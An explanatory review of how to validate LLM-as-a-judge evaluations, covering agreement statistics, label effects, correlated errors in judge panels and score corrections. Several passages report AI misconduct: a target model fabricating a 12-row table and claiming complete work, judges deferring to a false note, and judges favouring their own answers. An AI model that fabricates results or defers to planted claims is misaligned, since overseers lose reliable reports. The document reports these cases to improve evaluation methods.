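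| Prompt | No labels | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 |
| With criteria | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 |

With the first two prompts, adding labels greatly changed the verdicts. Gemma favoured summary 1 even after the labels were swapped, so it wasn't simply following them. The verdicts depended on whether labels were present, but the results don't show that the judge preferred one kind of author.

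The evidence on explanations is harder to interpret. For pairs that received the same verdict with and without labels, Tapwal and colleagues report that the explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula, (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, gives those values only if the similarity is about −0.5 to −0.6, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The figures may instead be another measure they define, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

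Another measure was how often an explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label than to one of the other label. The share was about 0.43 for Mistral 7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 0.10 for the other three judges. An explanation unaffected by labels would also be closer to one description or the other, so these shares need to be compared with the shares for explanations written without labels.

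Proof-Before-Preference kept the verdicts much steadier. Its many ties don't fully explain this, since the prompt with criteria also produced mostly ties until the labels appeared. But the test used small judges and nearly equal summaries. When Brown and colleagues made Sonnet 4.6 cite evidence for each requirement, the share of correct verdicts overturned by the false note fell only from 18% to 16%. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews reduced it to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Warnings don't always work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that could see an earlier score in the prompt. In the one case where it tried remedies, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence.

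### What a reader can check

Rationales are still useful for checks that don't depend on what caused the verdict, such as whether the judge understood the rubric. In another of Brown and colleagues' cases, a task asked for three distinct, non-empty macros (saved editing commands). The judge lowered the completeness score from 100 to 88, saying that two of them weren't "meaningful", though the task didn't require that. A reader can find this error by comparing the rationale with the task.

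A rationale also points to evidence that a person can look up. When a judge quotes a transcript, as Petri's does, a simple program can check that the quotation appears there. Checking may also show that the evidence is too thin. After a note claiming that the work was complete, one judge rated a database analysis 95% complete on the basis of a 12-row table the target had made up. The target's query log shows that it never queried the real table, which had 240,124 current salaries.

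Reading rationales can also reveal parsing errors. A program that searches a reply for "SAFE" will also find it inside "UNSAFE", so Gupta and colleagues' parser looks for the longer word first. If a parser records "UNSAFE" as "SAFE", the log will contain a "safe" verdict beside a reason that describes dangerous instructions.

Sometimes a rationale reveals a bias directly. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found judges that gave citations, even fake ones, as a reason for favouring an answer. But a rationale that mentions no improper influence isn't evidence that there was none. Brown and colleagues added a second pass that overturned any failing verdict for which the judge had cited no specific failure. This reduced the errors caused by the false note only from 18% to 16%.

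### When to change the input

To find out whether a name, an earlier score or a statement about consequences affected a verdict, an auditor has to change that detail and run the judge again, as when testing the effect of answer order or length. The auditor should also resend some requests unchanged to measure how often the verdict changes anyway. For example, the transcripts in an alignment audit may contain the target's name. Reading the judge's justifications won't show whether the name affected the scores, but removing it and grading the same transcripts again can.

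Researchers with access to a judge's weights can also alter the model's internal activity. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks for patterns of activity that occur with biased scores and alters those patterns to test whether they cause the bias.

Changing the input tests only the features that someone thought to change, and reading the judge's rationales can help someone choose which ones to try. Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity in its rationales, which would have been a good reason to swap the ethnicity labels, even though the swap showed almost no net effect.

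## What agreement with human labels shows

The usual way to validate a judge is to have people label some of the same items and count how often the judge agrees with them. This count is easy to misread, because two raters who assigned labels at random would still agree on some items.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

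Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose a judge and a person each mark 100 replies as "safe" or "unsafe" and agree on 85 of them. If both use each label half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If both mark 80% of the replies as safe, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.17 / 0.32 = 0.53. In the second case, a judge that marked every reply as safe would agree with the person 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

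Kappa depends on both how good the judge is and how common each label is, so kappas from different datasets are hard to compare.

### A gap too large for chance

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with human labels on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, in a study that produced about 541,000 judgments. Their main finding was the gap between raw agreement and kappa, which ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511.

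Rearranging the formula shows how large the gap should be:

pₒ − κ = pₑ(1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

If the raters use two labels equally often, pₑ is 0.5 and the gap is 1 − pₒ, the share of items on which they disagree. The table compares this prediction with the published gaps, averaged over the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Predicted gap (points) | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
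| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 | 38.6 |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 | 23.7 |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 | 10.2 |

The formula roughly predicts the gaps on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but the MT-Bench gap is more than twice what it predicts. If Gemini's two MT-Bench figures came from the same items, chance agreement would have to be about 0.69. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, which would make Gemini's kappa 0.77.

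The raw agreement and kappa figures probably cover different pairs. People could call a pair of MT-Bench answers a tie, and Norman and colleagues exclude those pairs from raw agreement but don't say that they also exclude them from kappa. If kappa includes the ties and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% raw agreement over all pairs, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. In that case, about half of Gemini's 34-point gap comes from adding the tied pairs and the rest from correcting for chance.

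Under the formula, balanced labels lower chance agreement. In the example above, it was 50% with balanced labels and 68% with unbalanced ones, and with three balanced labels it would be only 33%. Norman and colleagues instead say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, and they attribute MT-Bench's large gap to this. RewardBench's labels were also balanced, since the researchers randomised the order of the answers, but it has the smallest gap because the judges agreed with its labels most often.

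Raw agreement still overstates how well a judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. On untied pairs with balanced labels, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, compared with the 0.48 that Norman and colleagues give for MT-Bench. Their comparisons between judges on the same benchmark are also still useful because they calculated every judge's kappa the same way.

### The best judge depends on the benchmark

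Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. The table gives kappa, with each judge's rank in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
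| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Some of this movement means little, because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that neighbouring ranks differ by less than 0.01 on average. Llama 3.3 70B, in fifth place, agreed with people on 84.1% of untied pairs, and MiniMax M2.7, in 17th, agreed on 82.8%. With 2,391 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so sampling error alone could produce much of the 1.3-point difference.

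On JudgeBench, the same two judges scored 66.4% and 86.8%. JudgeBench is much smaller, but a 20-point difference is far larger than its sampling error. A developer who used MT-Bench to choose between these judges would not have seen this difference.

#### Preferred answers and correct answers

The benchmarks also use different kinds of label. MT-Bench labels record which answer an expert preferred. Experts can prefer different answers without either being wrong, so agreement measures how closely the judge's choices match the experts' choices. Agreement on JudgeBench measures accuracy, because its labels record which answer is correct.

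A judge that agrees with human preferences can still be bad at telling whether an answer is correct. GPT-4 usually agreed with the experts' preferences, but Zheng and colleagues also tested it on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the standard prompt, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Giving it a reference answer reduced the failures to 3 of 20.

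A judge's agreement with preference votes can support a claim that people like a model's answers, but it is weak evidence that the answers are right. It also matters who voted, since anonymous visitors to a public voting site may prefer different answers than experts do.

### When more than one label is defensible

People may also disagree because the instructions allow more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. Raters usually have to pick one label, so the record doesn't show whether they would have accepted another.

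Suppose 60 of 100 replies are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly toxic and 20 are borderline. People consider both labels reasonable for the borderline replies, but pick "not toxic" when they have to choose one. Judge A also rates both labels as reasonable for those replies, but picks "toxic". Judge B rates only "not toxic" as reasonable. Judge B's chosen labels match people's on all 100 replies, while Judge A's match on only 80.

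Suppose a developer wants to hold back every reply that someone could reasonably call toxic. If people could select every label they considered reasonable, they would flag 40 replies. Judge A would also flag 40, but Judge B would flag only 20, so Judge B would be the wrong choice for this job despite agreeing perfectly with the human labels.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for this problem in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. They asked each judge for a single label and, separately, for every label it considered reasonable. The judges differed greatly from one another in how they resolved unclear cases. When a judge labeled a news summary "not fluent", the probability that it also considered "fluent" reasonable ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, depending on the judge.

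In one comparison on that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on a standard agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Across the tasks, judges selected by single-label agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using all the labels that raters considered reasonable.

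These results show how badly the usual method can go wrong, but not how often it does. The datasets contained only single labels from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second label, and they tried a range of values. They recommend stating in the rubric how to resolve unclear cases, or adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. In their simulations, where single-label data already existed, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having both for every item.

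### L2-Bench's case for agreement as evidence

When people disagree, a judge can't match all of them, but Edgell and colleagues argue that agreement with human labels can still be good evidence in a judge's favor. For L2-Bench, their lesson-planning benchmark, they compared the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on 326 rubric criteria with the majority verdicts of teachers and other practitioners. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the majority on 92.3% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.746. The practitioners agreed with one another on 89.8% of verdicts, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters, was only 0.362.

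Edgell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued that validity depends on whether scores correspond to the real-world quality they are meant to describe. Raters don't have to agree perfectly for scores to be valid. The study's practitioners came from 45 countries and differed in how strictly they marked and how they thought languages should be taught. A majority vote cancels out some of these differences and leaves more of what the practitioners have in common. A judge that matches the majority has probably learned to recognise the qualities that practitioners agree on.

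The argument is reasonable, but comparing 0.746 with 0.362 makes the judge look better than it is. One reason, which Edgell and colleagues acknowledge, is that a majority is easier to match than an individual. Suppose each rater is independently right 90% of the time on pass-or-fail questions. Two raters then agree 82% of the time. The majority of three raters is right 97% of the time, so a fourth, equally accurate rater agrees with it 88% of the time.

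Another reason is that kappa depends on the mix of labels. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.84 among the practitioners, because they marked most criteria as passed, and about 0.70 between the judge and the majority. If chance agreement among the practitioners had also been 0.70, their 89.8% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.66 instead of 0.362.

The raw figures give a fairer comparison. Under the same assumptions as in the example, if practitioners agree with one another 89.8% of the time, another practitioner would match the majority of three about 94% of the time. The judge matched it 92.3% of the time, which is a good result for a judge that can mark thousands of answers cheaply.

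The judge's agreement with the practitioners may not hold for the other models on the leaderboard. All the model answers that the practitioners marked came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also became the judge. The nine ranked models score from 85.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) down to 50.7% (Magistral Small), and the judge may make different errors on weaker answers or on answers in another style. The top three are also only 2.1 points apart, and Edgell and colleagues accept that judging errors could account for differences of that size.

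Agreement with practitioners also can't show that a highly rated lesson plan helps students learn, because the benchmark doesn't test student learning. The judge could also agree with practitioners by relying on surface features that happen to correlate with good answers.

### Agreement depends on the task

A judge that agrees with people on one kind of work may not agree with them on another, even within a single subject. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark physics work that people had already marked. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 couldn't mark the plots because they didn't accept images. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly the judges and people ranked the work.

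| Work | Human marking | Judges' correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,151 school and textbook questions | Three markers, unanimous on 76.7% | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same questions, with the correct solution shown | As above | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| 771 university exam questions | One marker per question | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,400 plots from coding exercises | Three markers, correlation of about 0.8 with one another | 0.84 to 0.91 |
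| 55 scripts of five short essays | Five markers, correlation of 0.05 with one another | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The judges agreed well with people when a question had a definite answer or a plot had visible features to check, such as axes and units. The results for exam and textbook questions may overstate this agreement, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, and real students make different mistakes.

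On the essays, none of the judges' correlations could be distinguished from zero. Adding example essays with their marks to the prompt reduced the average error of the five judges' combined mark from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, less than the 6.8 points by which two human markers typically differed. But the combined mark's correlation with the human order was still only 0.03.

The judges gave roughly the marks that people give, but their marks did not track which essays people rated more highly. A small error means little here. The human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1, and almost none of that variation came from differences between essays that the markers agreed on. Averaging five markers' marks for each essay therefore leaves a standard deviation of at most about 2.9. By a rough calculation, a judge that gave every essay the average human mark, without reading any of them, would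 have an error of about 2.3 points, lower than the judges' 3.2.

These results also don't show that the judges are bad at marking essays. The markers agree so little that even a judge that ranked the scripts perfectly by quality would be expected to correlate at only about 0.4 with their average marks. Yeadon and colleagues likewise conclude that this way of marking essays can't support claims about ranking, whether a person or a model does the marking. The marks of Sunkavalli's judges correlated moderately with human marks on Brazilian exam essays, so the problem doesn't affect all essays.

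Labels for questions with definite answers can also be debatable. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer gave the force from the water alone, while the official solution also included the pressure of the air above it. All five judges gave the answer full marks without seeing the solution, while the human markers gave it none. In another case, the judges rejected 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. Both cases count as disagreements with the human label, although the first may come from an unclear question and the second is plainly the judges' mistake.

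Yeadon and colleagues advise checking whether human markers agree on a task before asking whether a model can mark it. How a judge model should be used also depends on whether someone needs an overall comparison or a verdict on each item. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain what speakers meant in 712 excerpts from interviews with teachers. A judge model's average scores for the five models broadly followed human ratings, but its scores for individual excerpts often diverged from people's, especially where the meaning was not literal. The researchers recommend using such a judge to eliminate weak models and leaving finer judgments to people. Even that recommendation rests on limited evidence, because people rated only 12 responses from each model.

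## Checking one judge against another

When researchers have no human labels, they usually check a judge against a second one or have a panel of judges vote. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more accurate as more people vote, if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently.

Suppose three judges each pick the wrong one of two answers on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of items and all three are right on 51.2%. They therefore agree on 52% of items, and a unanimous verdict is wrong 0.8 / 52 = 1.5% of the time. The majority is wrong on 10.4% of items, about half as often as a single judge.

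Now suppose one item in 20 misleads all three judges, perhaps because the wrong answer is fluent and confident. On the other items they err independently, often enough to keep each judge's overall error rate at 20%. All three are now wrong on 5.4% of items, and a unanimous verdict is wrong 8.7% of the time. The majority's error rate rises only from 10.4% to 11.4%. Shared errors do the most damage to unanimous verdicts, which people are most likely to trust.

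### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim gave 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles to five judges. Each battle also had a human vote, so they could measure what a second judge adds. They preregistered a common expectation, that judges often disagree with people about single answers but still rank systems much as people do. To meet it, the median kappa, which measures agreement on single answers, had to be below 0.6, and the median tau, which measures agreement on rankings, had to be above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the expectation failed.

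The last column of the table covers the 23 pairs of systems on which the human votes clearly favoured one system. It shows how many clear winners each judge found and how many of those matched the voters' choice.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Matching winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 |
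| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 20 of 21 |

The kappas understate how well the judges agree with voters. Han and Kim left out battles that voters called a tie, so a judge's tied verdict always counts as a disagreement. By a rough calculation, when the judges picked a winner, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter about 70% of the time and Luna about 54%.

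Luna's tau is probably low because it scored Anthropic's three systems 24.5 percentage points higher than voters did, and voters had ranked those three last. Sonnet and Opus also agreed with voters less than the two cheaper judges at the top of the table did. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but Han and Kim did not test this.

Ayyagari also found that leaderboards depend on the judge. On Arena-Hard, the rankings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Sonnet judges had a tau of 0.42 to 0.64, so they ordered 8 to 13 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Some of the difference may come from a limit on answer length that cut off longer answers, since the tau values are sensitive to that limit.

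Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in every run, but only 8 of those held with every judge that tested them. At least one of the other four failed because another judge's results were inconsistent between runs. Every judge's results contradicted the same two of the 15 expectations. The judges' agreement can't show whether those two expectations were wrong or the judges made the same mistake, and answer length may explain one of the two results.

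### What the second judge added

Han and Kim then tested the usual advice to repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider. They used the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, and kept a conclusion only if two judges found the same clear winner. On average, 80.4% of a single judge's conclusions matched the voters', compared with 90.2% of the conclusions two judges shared.

All of this improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the voters on the same 22 pairs and were wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other changed nothing. Luna matched the voters on 7 of 14 pairs by itself, and on 7 of the 8 pairs where either of the other judges agreed with it.

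Someone who had started with Haiku and kept only the conclusions that Luna confirmed would have discarded 15 correct conclusions and kept Haiku's single error.

Without human votes, a single conclusion shared by Haiku and Flash-Lite looks the same as one shared by Haiku and Luna. A difference appears over many comparisons, where Haiku and Luna reached a shared conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs. Such a low rate suggests that at least one of the two judges matches the voters poorly, but it doesn't show which. A high rate wouldn't guarantee that either judge matches the voters well, because two judges with the same bias would also agree often.

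More verdicts from the same judge don't solve the problem. In resampling tests on pairs where the human win rate was at least 10 percentage points from 50%, Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the voters' choice reliably on 22 of 23 pairs. Luna failed on 16 pairs even with the largest samples tested, of up to 100 verdicts.

These results come from only a few systems and depend heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim can't tell whether that setting caused Luna's poor agreement with voters. They also dropped a planned sixth judge for logistical reasons after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges.

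### Shared bias or noisy votes

All three low-cost judges picked a winner in 2,351 battles. They all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The difference could come from a bias the judges share or from the votes themselves, because each battle has only one vote. If a voter picks the answer that most readers would consider worse, every good judge will disagree with that vote.

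A simple model shows how much voter noise could explain. Suppose the judges have no shared bias, and each independently picks the answer most readers prefer 85% of the time. Suppose also that 25% of votes go to the other answer. Each judge then disagrees with 32.5% of votes. If these disagreements were independent, all three judges would disagree with 3.4% of votes. In this model, they all disagree with 15.6%, almost exactly the rate Han and Kim observed.

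The model works only if voters are so noisy that two of them would agree just 62.5% of the time, compared with 81% for the experts who graded MT-Bench. Han and Kim do find signs of substantial noise. When they averaged votes over whole pairs of systems, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion. The judges were also less likely to jointly disagree with voters where voters had a clearer preference.

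Some of their other results suggest that the judges share preferences. All five judges scored Mistral's systems 7 to 16 points lower than voters did, and Alibaba's 3 to 19 points lower. Each average covers at least 870 battles, so noise in individual votes should mostly cancel out. The judges may still have rated those systems more accurately than the voters did.

Arena, the company that runs the voting site, has studied the same question with more judges. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) reports that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim, the analysis used twelve judges and 1,460 English battles from 2026, including battles in which the judge had written one of the answers. The judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the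 time.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain that figure. If the twelve judges were always right when they agreed, and voters differed from them only through independent mistakes, two voters judging the same battle would agree only about 52% of the time, close to chance. This assumes the analysis left out tied votes. Battles on which all the judges agree should also be easier than the rest, so voters should agree on them more often than that. The judges therefore probably share some preferences that voters don't have.

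### Counting effective votes

Better reference labels make shared errors easier to measure. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used items that 100 people had labelled and took the majority label as correct. In the main test, nine judges from seven model families each labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.

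Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 9% of items. With a correlation of 0.391, both would be wrong on about 17%.

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges that would give an equally steady average. If k judges err independently, the variance of their average error is one judge's variance divided by k. Correlation makes the average less steady, so k has to be replaced by a smaller number:

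effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and adding more similar judges can't raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli found 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes on two other sets of language-reasoning items, and 1.99 on RewardBench.

In the main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones, where the majority was wrong on 36.9% of items.

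Part of the correlation comes from ambiguous items. When people are nearly evenly divided, the majority label may be only one of two reasonable readings, and several judges may choose the other. By Kohli's estimate, even ten human labels amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That range is a fairer standard for the nine judges than nine effective votes, though they still fall well short of it. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges had 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. The judges also shared a tendency to answer "contradiction" too often.

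Kohli recommends caution when the effective number of votes is less than half the number of judges. This rule is hard to apply fairly to panels of different sizes, because adding judges lowers the ratio even if the correlation (φ) stays the same. When φ is 0.391, a panel of three judges passes and a panel of four fails, although the panel of four provides slightly more information. Calculating φ also requires human labels, so people who use a panel because they don't have human labels can't calculate its effective number of votes.

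#### Different companies and different designs

Choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The pair with the highest correlation, 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94.

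Judges that work differently can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary judge models with two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison used 5,003 rubric decisions that people had also made. When the decision model Jev was confident and wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, they gave the same wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% for independent errors.

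Rao and Callison-Burch's results on essays by language learners show that agreement between judges can be misleading. Jev gave the same mark as the human raters on 13.4% of decisions, and two of the ordinary judges did so on 14.1% and 15.0%. On a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, Jev and the three ordinary judges averaged 0.38 with one another but 0.18 with the human marks. Most of the judges marked lower than people did, and this shared severity can produce the same pattern even if the judges don't misunderstand the essays in the same way. Rounding also exaggerates the gap, because nearly half of the human marks were averages halfway between two levels and were rounded up.

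### When a panel is worth its cost

A panel can be a sensible choice for someone who has no labels and doesn't know which judge is best. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were right on 67.5% of items on average, and their majority vote was right on 72.0%, a gain of 4.5 points over picking a judge at random. *Replacing Judges with Juries*, which proposed panels of smaller models, could report better results for panels because, as Kohli notes, it compared them with the average judge.

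The case for a panel is much weaker once someone can identify the best judge. The best single judge was right on 71.8% of Kohli's main items, about the same as the panel, and on each of the other three datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. More elaborate voting helped little. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy, or estimating their typical errors from the verdicts, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

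Finding the best judge requires labels, but a small set may be enough. Han and Kim recommend using one to find out which judge suits the task. With 200 human votes, for example, a judge that matches voters 70% of the time would usually stand out from one that matches them 54% of the time. Those votes would not be enough to separate two judges as close as Haiku and Flash-Lite, but the choice between those two hardly matters.

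Extra verdicts often cost little. Han and Kim spent about $157 on 60,000 replies, roughly a quarter of a cent each. Cost matters more in very large evaluations, where a cheap judge can settle the easy items and pass the uncertain ones to an expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to choose the cut-off. The expensive judge can only help on items that it gets right and the cheap one gets wrong, and there were few of those.

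When human labels aren't available, two or three judges from different providers are enough to reveal a serious disagreement, and using more than five adds almost nothing. If people can label a few items, the ones the judges disagree on are a good place to look for errors. People should also label a random sample of the items the judges agree on, because a mistake that all the judges make won't show up as a disagreement.

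## Correcting judge scores with human-labelled data

A random sample of human labels can expose mistakes that several judges share. It also shows how often a judge wrongly passes an answer and how often it wrongly fails one. With those two rates, a researcher can estimate the average score people would have given, but can't tell which individual verdicts are wrong.

### From pass rate to accuracy

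Suppose a judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Its *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of truly correct answers that it passes. Its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails. If a target's true accuracy is θ, the judge passes a share q₁ of the correct answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so the overall pass rate is

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

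If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the target's true accuracy is 70%, the judge passes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of the answers. This is close to the true accuracy only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The same judge's raw scores are too high for weak targets and too low for strong ones. It would pass 48% of the answers from a target that is 40% accurate, and 86.5% from one that is 95% accurate.

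The true gap between those two targets is 55 points, but the gap in the judge's scores is only 38.5 points, or 0.7 times as large. That factor is *Youden's J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by J because a judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference between targets. A judge with a J of 0 passes the same share of answers however accurate the target is, so its pass rate can't be used to estimate accuracy.

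Solving the equation for θ gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the judge above, a 69% pass rate gives (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 70%, the true accuracy. The formula can also give impossible results, such as −7% for a pass rate of 15%, usually because the error rates are wrong or the sample is small.

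### What the confidence interval must include

Researchers estimate a judge's error rates from a *calibration set*, a group of answers that both people and the judge have marked. They estimate sensitivity from the answers that people marked correct and specificity from the ones that people marked incorrect. A corrected score is therefore uncertain because both the test and the calibration set contain a limited number of answers.

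Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an interval that includes both. It is based on this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of calibration answers that people marked incorrect and correct. With 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the 95% interval in the example is about 70% ± 7.9 points. Using the uncorrected score and including only the uncertainty from the test answers would give 69% ± 2.9 points, which greatly overstates the precision. Grading an unlimited number of test answers would narrow the corrected interval only to ± 6.8 points, because the calibration set would still be small.

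The published interval also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, which makes it more reliable for small samples. In simulations with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

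Lee and colleagues also recommend choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to use for calibration. A researcher starts with a pilot of about ten of each, then collects more of the kind whose error rate contributes more uncertainty. In the example, the best split of 200 answers would be roughly 78 incorrect and 122 correct. This would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, from ± 7.9 points to ± 7.7, and it requires a way to find answers of each kind without paying people to label many extra ones.

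It might be better to use human labels alone. If people marked 200 randomly chosen answers from the target, the interval would be ± 6.4 points, narrower than the corrected judge's. The Rogan-Gladen estimator beats human labels alone only if the judge is quite accurate. Even in the most favourable case, where half the target's answers are correct, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.85 on both. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

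### Adjusting the human average

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. If the labelled answers come from the target itself, they are also direct evidence of how accurate it is. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses this evidence. Its refined version, PPI++, starts with the average human label and adjusts it:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

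Suppose people label 200 of the target's answers, chosen at random, and mark 66% as correct. The judge passes 65% of those answers and 69% of another 1,000 that nobody labelled. The labelled sample was probably slightly worse by chance, so the estimate should be higher than 66%. Weighting the 4-point difference between the judge's pass rates by λ = 0.57 gives 66 + 0.57 × 4 = 68.3%.

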